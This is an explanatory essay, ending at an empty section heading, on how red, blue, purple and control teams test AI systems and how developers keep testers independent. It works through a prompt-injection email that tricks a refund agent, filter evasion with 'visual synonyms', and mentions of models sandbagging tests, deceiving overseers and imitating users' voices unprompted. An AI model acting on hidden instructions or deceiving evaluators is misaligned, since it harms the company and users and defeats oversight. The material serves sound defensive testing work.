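# Red, blue and purple teams for testing AI systems: independence, shared lessons, and scheduled or unannounced exercises

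## What do red, blue and purple teams do when the target is an AI system?

In red teaming, an organisation lets a group of people attack its plans or systems so that it learns its weaknesses before an enemy does. The attackers form the red team and the defenders form the blue team. When both sides study the attacks together to improve the defence, practitioners call it purple teaming. AI developers borrowed these terms from computer security, which had borrowed them from the military, and some of the words changed meaning in the process.

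### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the team colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Some red teams worked on real equipment. From the early 1970s, the US Navy ran a programme that looked for weaknesses through which the Soviet Union might endanger American missile submarines. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) lists it among the longest-established red teams in the Department of Defense. The Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, counted devil's advocates and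 independent advisers as red teams, as well as stand-in enemies, because all of them challenge an organisation's assumptions.

In computer security, the term "red team" narrowed to mean a group that attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) had red teams assessing the security of classified systems in the 1980s, and in the 1990s similar groups were called "tiger teams". The best-known early exercise was the 1997 edition of Eligible Receiver, a war game that the Pentagon's Joint Staff held every year. Kenneth Minihan, then the NSA's director, wanted it to show senior officers how exposed their networks were. Slate's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016) recounts his proposal to launch a real attack on those networks. The attackers came from the NSA's defensive branch and played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba. The podcast Malicious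 Life adds that Minihan wanted a "no notice" exercise, one that begins without warning. According to the National Security Archive, a non-governmental research group at George Washington University, the exercise led directly to the organisation that later became US Cyber Command.

Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red teaming" unless they had a background in the military or in security. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming event. Their working definition of AI red teaming is structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. When the developer helps to run the session, there is no unsuspecting defender as there was in Eligible Receiver, so testers can learn how the model behaves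 but not whether anyone at the company would have noticed a real attack.

### The four roles

The most detailed published rules for dividing the roles come from European finance. The current version of the European Central Bank's framework, *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), sets out how professional testers carry out realistic attacks on an institution's live systems without the defenders' knowledge. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires designated financial firms to undergo such tests, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) specifies how, following TIBER-EU closely.

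Regulators wrote these texts for banks, insurers and exchanges rather than AI developers, although the ECB notes that organisations of any size and in other sectors can use its framework. The table adapts the division of labour to AI.

| Team | Task | What it knows about the exercise | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Attacks the system, with permission, to find weaknesses | The plan of attack and its limits; its knowledge of the defences varies | A record of what it tried, how often each attack worked and what harm could follow |
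| Blue team | Builds the safeguards, watches live use and responds to attacks | Date and target if the exercise is scheduled; nothing until the end if it is unannounced | Alerts, incident notes and countermeasures, and later the fixes |
| Purple team | Brings attackers and defenders together over the same attacks | Both sides' records | An agreed account of what failed, with changes to make and attacks to repeat |
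| Control team | Manages the risks of an unannounced exercise and can stop it | Everything, including the fact that it is an exercise | Approvals, a log of risks and decisions to continue, pause or stop |

"Purple" can refer to an activity or a permanent team. The Commission defines purple teaming as a "collaborative testing activity" that involves the testers and the blue team. A large organisation may also have a permanent purple team that organises this work. A company that claims to have a purple team may therefore mean a meeting after each exercise or a few staff with their own budget.

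The control team used to be called the "white team", and the name still causes confusion. In 2003, the Defense Science Board found that the US Missile Defense Agency had a white team whose job was to get the red and blue teams to exchange information, which is closer to what a purple team does.

### Who counts as blue

The Defense Science Board used "blue" for the owner of whatever activity the red team challenges, such as the office that runs the submarine programme or the engineers who design the missile shield. The European Commission uses it for the people who defend a firm's networks against attack and do not know that a test is under way. Its examples are the security operations centre (where analysts watch for intrusions), infrastructure services, the helpdesk and incident handling.

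An AI developer has both builders and watchers, and they may hardly know one another. Builders train the model to refuse harmful requests, write the filters that screen its inputs and outputs, and decide which tools it may use. They work over weeks and want a large set of successful attacks to learn from. Watchers follow live traffic, investigate odd accounts, and block or shut down harmful activity. They may have only minutes to find one attack among a great many ordinary conversations.

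Anyone who reads a red-team result therefore needs to know which blue team it concerns. The share of attacks that a filter stops shows how well the builders did their work, but the share that somebody notices (the detection rate) also depends on the watchers. Advance warning makes an analyst look harder, but it doesn't change how an existing filter works unless the filter's author adjusts it before the attack.

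### Three targets

A red team can aim at the model, at the product around the model, or at the organisation's ability to notice and respond.

Testers can probe the model, meaning the trained network on its own, by sending it text, images or other input. Majumdar and colleagues call this micro-level red teaming. It is done before deployment to find the limits of what the model can do and the unusual cases in which it misbehaves. The exercise needs a red team that understands language models and builders who can act on the findings. It may also need outside experts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends bringing in chemists or virologists when the concern is that the model could help with weapons, and psychologists when the concern is harm to users' mental health. Watchers have no part because there is no live traffic to monitor, and a control team would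 have nothing to keep secret.

The product is the model together with the software that feeds it documents, stores its memory and lets it act. Its weak point may have nothing to do with machine learning, such as an account with too many permissions or a payment interface that accepts any request from the agent. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. The red team needs conventional hacking skills as well as AI skills, and the product's builders include ordinary software engineers. Purple teaming is worthwhile at this level because attackers and defenders often cannot tell which layer failed until they compare records.

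The organisation is the hardest of the three to test. The ECB contrasts its TIBER-EU tests with penetration tests, which look for technical faults, often in a single system in isolation. A TIBER-EU test also covers people and processes, and examines protection, detection and response together. All four roles are necessary. The people watching for attacks must not know about the test, so the organisation needs a control team that does.

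A good result at one level is weak evidence about the others. A product can leak customer data through its login page even if its model resists manipulation. An easily manipulated model may do little damage if the software around it permits only trivial actions.

### One email, four roles

A retailer might use a language model to answer customer service emails, and let it look up orders and issue refunds without human approval. An attacker could email a complaint about a broken kettle and add a paragraph, formatted like an internal note, falsely claiming that a supervisor has approved a refund of the customer's last five orders to a new account. This is a prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that the model is supposed to treat as data. The model may act on them because it receives both instructions and data as text.

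The red team wrote the email. Before sending it, the team chose the goal (getting money out of the company), picked a plausible attacker to imitate (a fraudster with an ordinary customer account and no inside help) and prepared several versions of the false note. It kept every version and the agent's response to each.

The builders chose their defences long before the attack arrived. They may have trained the model to ignore instructions inside customer emails, put a filter in front of it, or written a rule in the payment software that refunds go only to the card that paid. Any one of these could stop the kettle email. If none does, the watchers have to catch it. An alert on unusual refunds may fire, and an analyst has to decide whether the cause is fraud, a software fault or a run of legitimate refunds, then freeze the payment and look for similar emails.

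The control team knows throughout that the kettle email is a drill. It agreed beforehand that the new account would belong to the company, so no money would be lost. It learns of any alarm the analysts raise, and steps in if they are about to shut down customer service for everybody or report a crime to the police.

Purple work begins when the red and blue teams compare their records. Suppose the red team logged a refund at 10:14, and the blue team's analysts logged an alert at 10:52 and closed it as a false alarm. Either record alone would explain little, but by comparing them the teams can see that the filter missed the false note, that the payment software accepted a new account without a check, and that the alert worked but gave the analyst no way to see the email behind the refund. A different person is responsible for each fault, and each needs a different repair.

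### Varying answers and lasting weaknesses

With ordinary software, the teams could stop after finding the fault, correcting the code and rerunning the attack. Two properties of language models make the process longer.

The same email can produce different results each time it is sent, because developers usually let a language model choose partly at random among likely next words. The agent may refuse the refund nine times and grant it the tenth, so a red team has to estimate how often an attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If an email works one time in fifty, a tester who sends it ten times has an 82% chance of seeing no refund, while a fraudster who sends it two hundred times has a 98% chance of getting at least one. Even 300 failures in a row do not prove that the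 agent is safe, because they are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a success rate of about 1%. Repeated attempts are somewhat easier for defenders to detect, since two hundred nearly identical emails are more noticeable than one.

Spring and Bawa, officials at CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, argue in *AI Red Teaming* that this does not set AI apart, because ordinary software can be unpredictable too. Their main example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that caused several deaths in the 1980s because operations sometimes ran in the wrong order, a fault that testers find hard to reproduce. Security testers have indeed met chance before, but an engineer who finds such a fault can remove it, whereas the random choice of words in a language model is part of its normal design. Even with the randomness set to zero, a small change in the email's wording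 can still change the answer.

The other property is that many weaknesses have no complete cure. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, for over a decade, but Sinha and colleagues judge that the field has made little progress against them. By contrast, a small change to the code often closes an ordinary security hole. This difference is also one of degree, because some weaknesses in conventional systems also lack a complete fix. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors that has no general fix, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure but entrenched system by which networks tell each other where to send internet traffic. The industry manages both by blocking known attacks, making new ones harder and layering defences.

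For AI they recommend the same habits and a change in how red teams report, which is to separate the class of weakness from the particular attack. In the retailer's case, the class is "instructions hidden in incoming text" and the attack is the kettle email. The builders can make that email fail and mark it as fixed while the product remains vulnerable to other attacks of the same class, perhaps for as long as it is in use. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a fraudster gains when the model does fail. A rule that refunds go only to the original card limits that gain better than another round of training, because the rule does not depend on the model being right.

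### A branch of cybersecurity, or a field of its own

If security teams have met both problems before, AI red teaming might belong to them. Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, take this position and call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. Their main argument is that an attacker will exploit whichever weakness is easier, whether it lies in the model or in the software. A red team that tests only one of the two is therefore no longer imitating an attacker, which is its purpose.

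A literature review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams adds evidence that the two communities work separately. None of the papers described a cyber red team exploiting an AI component. None of the AI papers reported agreeing terms before the test, scanning the target or analysing its vulnerabilities. Published papers are an imperfect guide because company red teams publish only part of what they do. Still, the gap is consistent with the review's criticism that AI red teams concentrate on the model and seldom ask who would attack it, with what resources, and whether that person has an easier route.

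Security teams can also offer written rules of engagement, shared toolkits, and procedures for telling every affected company about a new weakness before the public hears of it. The paper describes a case where no such procedure was in place. Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. The paper argues that computer security has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected household devices, and that extending its institutions again would be cheaper than building new ones.

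Those who disagree argue that AI systems differ fundamentally from conventional software. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses) with their own rules. They fear that a security framework would impose the wrong structure while the technology is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues themselves provide some of the best support for this view. Cyber red teams mainly consider harm to the organisation that hired them, but a chatbot can harm its user, or a stranger whom the user attacks with its help, without affecting the company's own systems. When an agent is misaligned, meaning that it acts against its developers' intentions, the software under test becomes the adversary. The closest equivalent in security is a dishonest employee. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want AI testers to learn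 from cybersecurity, concede that its methods may not transfer well to systems that behave probabilistically and whose failures are partly social.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, and that an organisation can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting proper controls around them. This is convincing for the refund agent, where a fraudster causes a loss through the payment software and a security team would know how to deal with both. It is less convincing for a model that gives dangerous advice on chemistry, because the answer itself may be the harm and there is no payment rule to stop it. The training-data case does not decide between the two camps either, since a disclosure centre devoted to AI could have warned Google just as well. Their argument is therefore strongest for tests of the product and the organisation,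 where an AI developer can adopt most of the security profession's rules unchanged. Tests of the model need more specialised expertise and probably separate channels for reporting findings.

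## How do AI developers keep their own red teams independent?

Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the safety testing at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic still takes place inside the companies. An in-house red team looks for faults in a product its employer wants to sell, and the colleagues whose work it criticises may control its budget or its members' careers.

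A red team is independent to the extent that the target's builders cannot stop it from choosing its attacks, carrying them out and reporting the results. A contractor can have very little of this independence, while an employee can have a good deal, as internal auditors do in many companies.

### Where Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA put their attackers

Google has a dedicated AI Red Team alongside its traditional one. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), co-written by Google's director of red teaming, Daniel Fabian, describes how the two teams divide the work. The AI Red Team first chooses an attacker to imitate, such as a foreign government, a criminal group or a dishonest employee. It then defines the attacker's goal and capabilities and plans a route to that goal. Some routes start with an ordinary break-in, because attacking a model may require access to the internal systems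 that feed it. In those cases, the traditional red team may break in first and give the AI Red Team the access it needs.

According to Fabian and Rosenblatt, the AI Red Team has few constraints on what it may target, although written rules of engagement limit its methods. After each exercise, the team writes up the results as "attack narratives" and shares them with the groups concerned. It also draws on work by Google's Trust and Safety team, which tests for abusive content, and on adversarial research at Google DeepMind. Fabian and Rosenblatt believe that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product and can act or reach sensitive information. Their team therefore seems to concentrate on products and the company's defences, and to leave much of the testing of the bare model to others.

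Microsoft has a central AI Red Team that works across the company and had tested 100 products when it published *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). A central team does not depend on a single product group for its work, so if one product manager resents its findings, it can still work for the rest of the company. It can also recognise a fault that it has already found in a different product.

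When NVIDIA introduced its AI red team, it described a single group of security testers and data scientists "under the banner of information security". The company had considered dividing each assessment among existing groups, with security testers looking for conventional vulnerabilities, machine-learning researchers probing the model, and a responsible-AI team examining harm and abuse. It preferred to combine these skills in one team or in adjacent ones because the members learned from each other. Its security testers began to appear on academic papers, and its data scientists were credited with CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA does not mention it, but a mixed team also avoids relying only on machine-learning researchers to test the model, when some of them may have helped to train it.

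All three companies have a dedicated red team, but it matters more who the head of that team reports to, because a dedicated team can still depend on a product chief who is able to cut it. The published accounts give little detail on this. Fabian's job title suggests that Google's AI Red Team belongs to a larger red-teaming department, but he and Rosenblatt don't say who the team reports to, who funds it, or whether it has any power over releases. NVIDIA places its team within information security but doesn't say who that department reports to.

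### Seventeen interviews in China

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China, most of them junior, who test generative AI or do closely related work. They found the first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Ten worked for technology companies, including two at firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and two had worked on government projects. Participants were aged 19 to 35, more than half had been red teaming for less than a year, and only two were women. The first two interviews tested the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

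In several of the organisations, the same people did red and blue work. One safety researcher described a working day that began with reading about new threats, went on to simulated attacks and ended with a report suggesting improvements. An engineer on a virtual try-on app for make-up and clothes said her team agreed each day who would attack which part, and afterwards identified "where and how to fix the problems". Ren and colleagues attribute this overlap to limited resources and the constant adaptation that generative AI requires. Suggesting a repair doesn't compromise a tester's independence, and most good reports include a suggestion. Independence is at risk when the same person makes the repair and then certifies that it works. The interviews contain clearer evidence of people proposing repairs than of people approving their own repairs.

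Testing usually came late. Eleven participants said it happened after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a missed launch date. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later.

Another described an attack on weather-prediction software. He and his colleagues got in through a back door and paused the sensors connected to the AI system. They also made up entertaining reports of weather disasters, which managers at first thought might promote the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders couldn't fix it.

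Both men worked for outside testing firms, but that did not protect them, because a testing firm's managers have a client to please and want the next contract. An AI developer that hires outside testers therefore still has to decide who can tell them to stop.

The first of the two also recalled a government project in which six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. In another case, the red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues see an imbalance of power in these numbers. The headcount alone is weak evidence for that, because a red team needs to find only one of the many ways in that a blue team has to guard. The difference in rank is more worrying, because a junior tester who thinks the design is wrong has to say so to senior engineers who outnumber the red team almost three to one. The tester who recalled the government project said that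 the red team was under social pressure throughout such exercises, and that his boss had warned it early on not to be too harsh.

He also said that his team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test models with, but good examples were scarce. He began using ChatGPT to write many versions of each example, and his colleagues adopted the method. Eventually, he said, the red team was leading the exercises instead of the blue team, as better tools partly made up for its shortage of staff.

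Closeness to the developers caused a different problem. A university researcher said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults in that training, which leads them into the defenders' "trap" and makes them less creative. When a risk-management expert tested a government chatbot, his manager told the team to use its imagination and skip any method already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is risky for language models, because an old attack that nobody repeats may still work.

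Ren and colleagues' sample cannot show how common these problems are, because snowball sampling tends to find people who know one another and share the same complaints. Nearly everyone interviewed was on the testing side, so the managers' reasons are reported second-hand. A manager who called off an attack may have feared disrupting a live weather service. The remark about familiarity comes mainly from one university researcher. Ren and colleagues did not compare independent teams with integrated ones or measure whether pressure from managers led to worse products, and their interviews provide little information about the largest American developers. They do identify several plausible ways an in-house red team can fail, and a company can check itself for each.

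### Six rules of separation

Neither Google nor NVIDIA publishes a full set of rules for keeping its red team separate from its builders. The failures described in these interviews, the law for European banks and Google's testing of its Gemini models together suggest six rules.

Red teamers should have no part in building what they attack, so that they don't share the builders' blind spots or go easy on their own work. At the retailer whose agent issues refunds, the engineer who wrote the rule that refunds go only to the original card will probably test that rule well, but may never check whether someone can talk the agent into changing the card on file. A small company can apply this separation to each product, so that engineers attack only what somebody else built. The separation should also cover software that does the red team's work. Developers increasingly use language models to judge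 whether an answer is harmful, and Kumari reports a warning from Anthropic that such judges may favour models made by the same company. A red team that grades its attacks with its employer's own model should therefore at least check a sample of the grades by hand.

The team should report to someone outside the product group. Otherwise the manager responsible for the launch date also writes the testers' performance reviews, and testers will find it hard to ignore that manager's hint to let the blue team win. Information security is a natural place for the team, as at NVIDIA, but it is biased towards risks to the company. The main risks that NVIDIA's team looks for are technical compromise, reputational damage and regulatory breaches, and a team working from such a list can overlook harm to users. NVIDIA tries to correct for this by including harm and abuse in its testing framework, so that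 security staff consider them during each assessment.

The red team needs its own budget and the right to choose its scope. Without these, it may test only for harms that somebody else has thought of and miss all the others, however diligently it works. On one social media platform in Ren and colleagues' study, four people checked the comments that a chatbot wrote under users' posts. Each had part of a keyword list, and their discussions did not go beyond the list. A risk-management expert started from a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government's chatbot would repeat them.

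A red team's funding matters more for AI than for ordinary software, because testers must repeat each attack many times to estimate its success rate, which takes computing power. An engineer at an e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that firms trying to catch up with the market leaders think of security as avoiding mistakes and keeping user traffic. Ren and colleagues add that these firms tend to use their scarce processors to make models more capable. If the red team has to ask the product group for computing time, the product group in effect decides how much testing the red team can do.

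Some tests should be kept from developers, because developers who know the questions will prepare for them, even if they mean well. Ren and colleagues noticed that when defenders see the red team's list of attack types in advance, they strengthen the system against those types and the attacks lose their value. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model can also score well just because it has seen them before.

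Google DeepMind's "assurance evaluations" for Gemini are designed to prevent this. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024), a group outside the model's development team runs them, usually at the end of a training run or at another milestone. The group keeps its test sets from the developers and gives them only general findings. The developers might learn that the model handles a certain kind of harmful request badly, but not which requests it failed on, so they have to improve its behaviour in general instead of correcting the failures one by one.

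This arrangement separates the people who write the test from those who prepare the model for it, but both work for the same company. Each time the group shares general findings, it also reveals something about the test, so it has to keep writing new questions. Kumari reports that Anthropic also recommends new and varied test data.

The person who decides on release should receive the red team's report unedited. A finding may lose its urgency as it passes through several managers, even though each of them can believe they have only made it clearer. The European Commission's rules for testing banks guard against this. During the attack, the testers report at least once a week to the control team and to the test managers, who are officials of the supervising authority. Within four weeks of the attack's end, the testers write their own report, which the control team must pass to the blue team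 and the test managers without undue delay. Only the test managers can ask for sensitive information to be left out. The bank later writes a summary of the findings, but by then the officials have seen the original. An AI developer could copy this by letting the product group attach a reply to the report without changing its text. Google's attack narratives go to "relevant stakeholders", who may or may not include the person who approves the release.

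Lastly, the company should state in advance what power the red team has to delay a release. If it has none, a product may ship even when everyone agrees that a finding is serious. But a full veto would give the decision to a team that sees a product's risks more clearly than its benefits, and if any severe rating stopped a launch, testers would face more pressure to give milder ones. A weaker option is a pause that a named executive can end, but only in writing and with reasons. NVIDIA describes a similar rule for its security standards in general, under which a system should ideally be out of compliance only if management has filed and approved an exception. The European rules offer no model here, because banks undergo these tests on systems that are already in use, so there is no launch to postpone.

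### The case for keeping attackers close

Each of these rules has drawbacks, and there is a reasonable case for ignoring some of them. A tester who sits with the developers knows how the system works. An outsider may spend weeks finding out what an insider learns in a morning, and may run out of time before reaching the parts most worth testing. Under European Commission rules, if a bank's testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue to the next stage. Some real attackers are also insiders, so a well-informed red team can still be realistic.

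Closeness also lets the red team speak up while a design is still easy to change. Suppose the retailer is still deciding whether its agent may issue refunds without human approval. A red teamer at that meeting can explain in five minutes how a fraudster would use the permission. If the same objection comes a week before launch, acting on it means rewriting the payment software. In the weather-prediction case, the attackers arrived last, the defect was in the architecture, and nobody was in a position to repair it. Kumari similarly argues that in-house testing lets developers find weaknesses during training and adjust their safeguards before deployment.

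Engineers also fix a fault faster when the person who found it can show it to them. Fabian and Rosenblatt call Google's red team a "sparring partner" for its defenders, a role that requires the two teams to meet regularly.

Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, because late testing provoked much of the resistance they recorded. But they also report that close contact with developers makes the attacks predictable, and they suggest bringing in people from outside the organisation to counter this. One testing firm in their study did something similar by placing aggressive users among its professional red teamers.

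A red team's independence need not conflict much with its knowledge of the system, because pay, reporting lines and control of scope have little to do with what testers know. A company can move all three out of the product group and still give its red team every design document. Information is harder to separate, and it makes sense for most of it to flow one way, so that the red team sees the builders' plans but the builders don't see upcoming attacks.

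There is little evidence that knowing a system's design narrows the testers' imagination, and hiding the design from all of them would sacrifice a lot. A more limited precaution is to brief some testers and leave the others to find their own way in, as most real attackers must. Advising on a design and attacking it should also be separate jobs. Someone who helped plan the refund agent has a stake in its success, so a colleague should attack the finished product. A team of fifty, the largest in Ren and colleagues' study, could easily divide the work this way, but a team of four would need outside help.

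### What DORA requires of a bank's own testers

European law turns several of these ideas into obligations. The tests that DORA prescribes go by the name of threat-led penetration testing, or TLPT, because they imitate the attackers who actually threaten the firm. A firm may use its own staff as testers if it meets three conditions, which appear in Springlex's *Requirements for testers for the carrying out of TLPT* (2022), an unofficial reprint of the relevant article:

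1. The competent authority has approved the use of internal testers.
2. The authority has verified that the firm has sufficient dedicated resources, and has ensured that it avoids conflicts of interest while designing and carrying out the test.
3. The threat intelligence provider, which researches the likely attackers and proposes scenarios, comes from outside the firm.

These apply on top of the requirements for all testers, which include proven expertise, professional indemnity insurance and either certification or adherence to a formal code of conduct.

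The third condition limits the firm's control over the test's scope. An outside provider proposes the scenarios, and the leader of the firm's control team selects at least three of them after hearing from the testers and the authority's test managers. This prevents the firm from confining the test to attacks it already knows how to stop.

The European Commission's regulation also requires the firm to have a written policy on internal testers and to review it periodically. The policy must include criteria for judging the testers' suitability, competence and possible conflicts of interest, and must provide for their training. The team must have a test lead and at least two other members, all of whom must have worked for the firm, or for a technology provider in the same corporate group, for the preceding 12 months. The firm must make sure that the testers have enough resources and that assigning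 them to the test does not weaken its everyday defences. It must also disclose its use of internal testers in the papers that start the test, in the red team's report and in the summary for the authority.

The twelve-month rule is surprising if familiarity is a danger. It prevents a firm from hiring testers for a single exercise and calling them its own, but it also means that everyone on the team has had time to get to know the systems. For a fresh view, DORA relies on the outside intelligence provider and, from time to time, outside testers.

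The regulation does not directly ban all mixing of red and blue work. Staff of the threat intelligence provider may not do blue-team work for the firm at the same time, but there is no equally direct ban for internal testers, who are covered only by the firm's own conflict-of-interest criteria and the authority's check. A bank could therefore try to argue that a security analyst may attack the network one quarter and go back to defending it the next. An AI developer with few specialists will be tempted by the same argument, but would do better to write down which jobs a person may not combine and for how long.

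The article that Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces requires a firm that uses internal testers to contract external ones every three tests. The European Commission counts a team with both internal and external members as internal, so a mixed team does not meet this requirement. A firm must normally test at least every three years, although the authority can change the interval. If a firm tests only that often and uses outsiders only when it has to, nine years can pass between external tests. An AI developer that adopted the same ratio would have to test much more often for the external tests to be useful, since it may replace its models several times a year.

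A bank's supervisor can refuse its choice of testers. An AI company that adopted the rules voluntarily would also need a substitute for that supervisor, such as a board committee with no responsibility for the launch. The committee could check the red team's resources and conflicts of interest before each major exercise, but it would still belong to the company. Even with all these precautions, the EU does not accept internal testers at banks it classes as significant, which the European Central Bank generally supervises directly.

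## What do outside testers add, and on what terms do they work?

An AI developer usually decides whether to bring in outside testers, whom to choose and what to show them. Outsiders can supply knowledge that the company lacks, and they have less reason than its employees to want a launch to go ahead. The contract largely determines how much they can find and how much of it the public hears.

Outside testers commonly work under one of four arrangements. Invited experts are individuals, such as virologists or lawyers, who try out a model at the company's request. Contracted testers are organisations that apply their own methods to a model, usually just before its release. Government institutes, mainly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test by voluntary agreement with the company. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access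 close to an employee's.

| Arrangement | Access | Duration | Payer | Control of scope | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | A version of the model or product that the company selects | One testing campaign | The company | The company, with suggestions from the experts | The company summarises the findings |
| Contracted testers | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Days or weeks | The company, or the tester's donors | The tester picks the methods; the company sets dates and access | Usually after the company's review |
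| Government institutes | Whatever the company agrees to share | Continuing, with separate tests | Taxpayers | Institute and company agree it | Depends on the agreement |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems, records and staff, within limits | Weeks or months | The company, or the evaluator's donors | Both sides negotiate it; the evaluator may set priorities within it | Ranges from company approval to free publication with limited redactions |

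### How OpenAI uses invited experts

OpenAI has invited outside red teamers since launching the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign. Its own staff first decide which areas to test, because they have seen the early results and know what the model is likely to do well. For each area, they try to state who might be harmed, by whom and how. They then look for testers who know the subject, such as people with expertise in natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, or experience of misinformation and bias in images for DALL-E 3. The company also considers testers' age, gender, education, location and language.

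Outside experts can start testing at any of several stages, each with drawbacks. Testing a model without safeguards reveals what it is capable of, but that model is harder to use and differs from what the public will get. A version with most of its safeguards is closer to the final product but may still lack the monitoring and account bans that come with release. Only the released product includes everything, and by then the public is already using it. Experts who test before launch can therefore teach the people who build the safeguards a lot, but they can offer very little to the people who monitor its use.

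OpenAI gives its experts written instructions. These leave the experts free to explore when the aim is to find new risks, and prescribe topics and types of attacker when the aim is to check known ones. Some experts use the ordinary product, while others use a direct connection for automated testing or a platform that shows several answers side by side. They report each finding in a set format, which usually includes the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, and a risk rating with reasons. The company's teams then decide whether an existing policy covers the example and, if not, whether to write one.

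Ahmad and colleagues report some useful discoveries by outside testers. Testers of DALL-E got past a filter on sexual images with "visual synonyms", harmless words for things that look like the forbidden content, and OpenAI strengthened the filter before launch. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. These are OpenAI's own examples, and they don't show how many faults the testers missed or whether an in-house team would have found the same ones.

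Experts can also suffer psychological harm from reading harmful material for days, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. They also note that a tester who sees a model early may gain an advantage in research or business. They concede that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold a company to account for the risks testers find. An expert who fills in a form for OpenAI cannot set those thresholds or hold the company to account.

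### Contracts for testing before release

Organisations with their own methods can go further. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how several of them tested GPT-5's ability to work unaided over long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. Some received versions without safeguards. Others could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

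Outsiders sometimes check a company's work instead of repeating it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the computing power to run such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and changed the experiment in response. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls such a review "confirmation" and distinguishes it from assessments that apply independent methods. Reviewers can catch a mistake in the developer's reasoning, but they are less likely to notice a danger that the developer never thought to test for.

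OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it cites assessments of GPT-5 and o1 that testers published after such a review. But the contract excerpts it has released define its confidential information broadly, to include the terms of the contract and anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model.

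METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. METR also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, without pay. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic could review and edit that summary, but METR had final approval. Readers still can't see what Anthropic changed.

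A lack of time can restrict testers as much as secrecy does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four and had to narrow its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, suggests that independent work often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another nonprofit, told NPR that evaluators often have 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short tests also leave less time for the repeated attempts needed to test language models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that limited access, information and time make evaluations less rigorous.

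Government institutes have an advantage because they do not depend on fees from AI companies. OpenAI calls its work with CAISI a voluntary collaboration, and Anthropic values the close contact between its engineers and those of both institutes, which has also led to repairs. But either company could end a voluntary arrangement, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

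### Six days, three weeks and sixty-one pages

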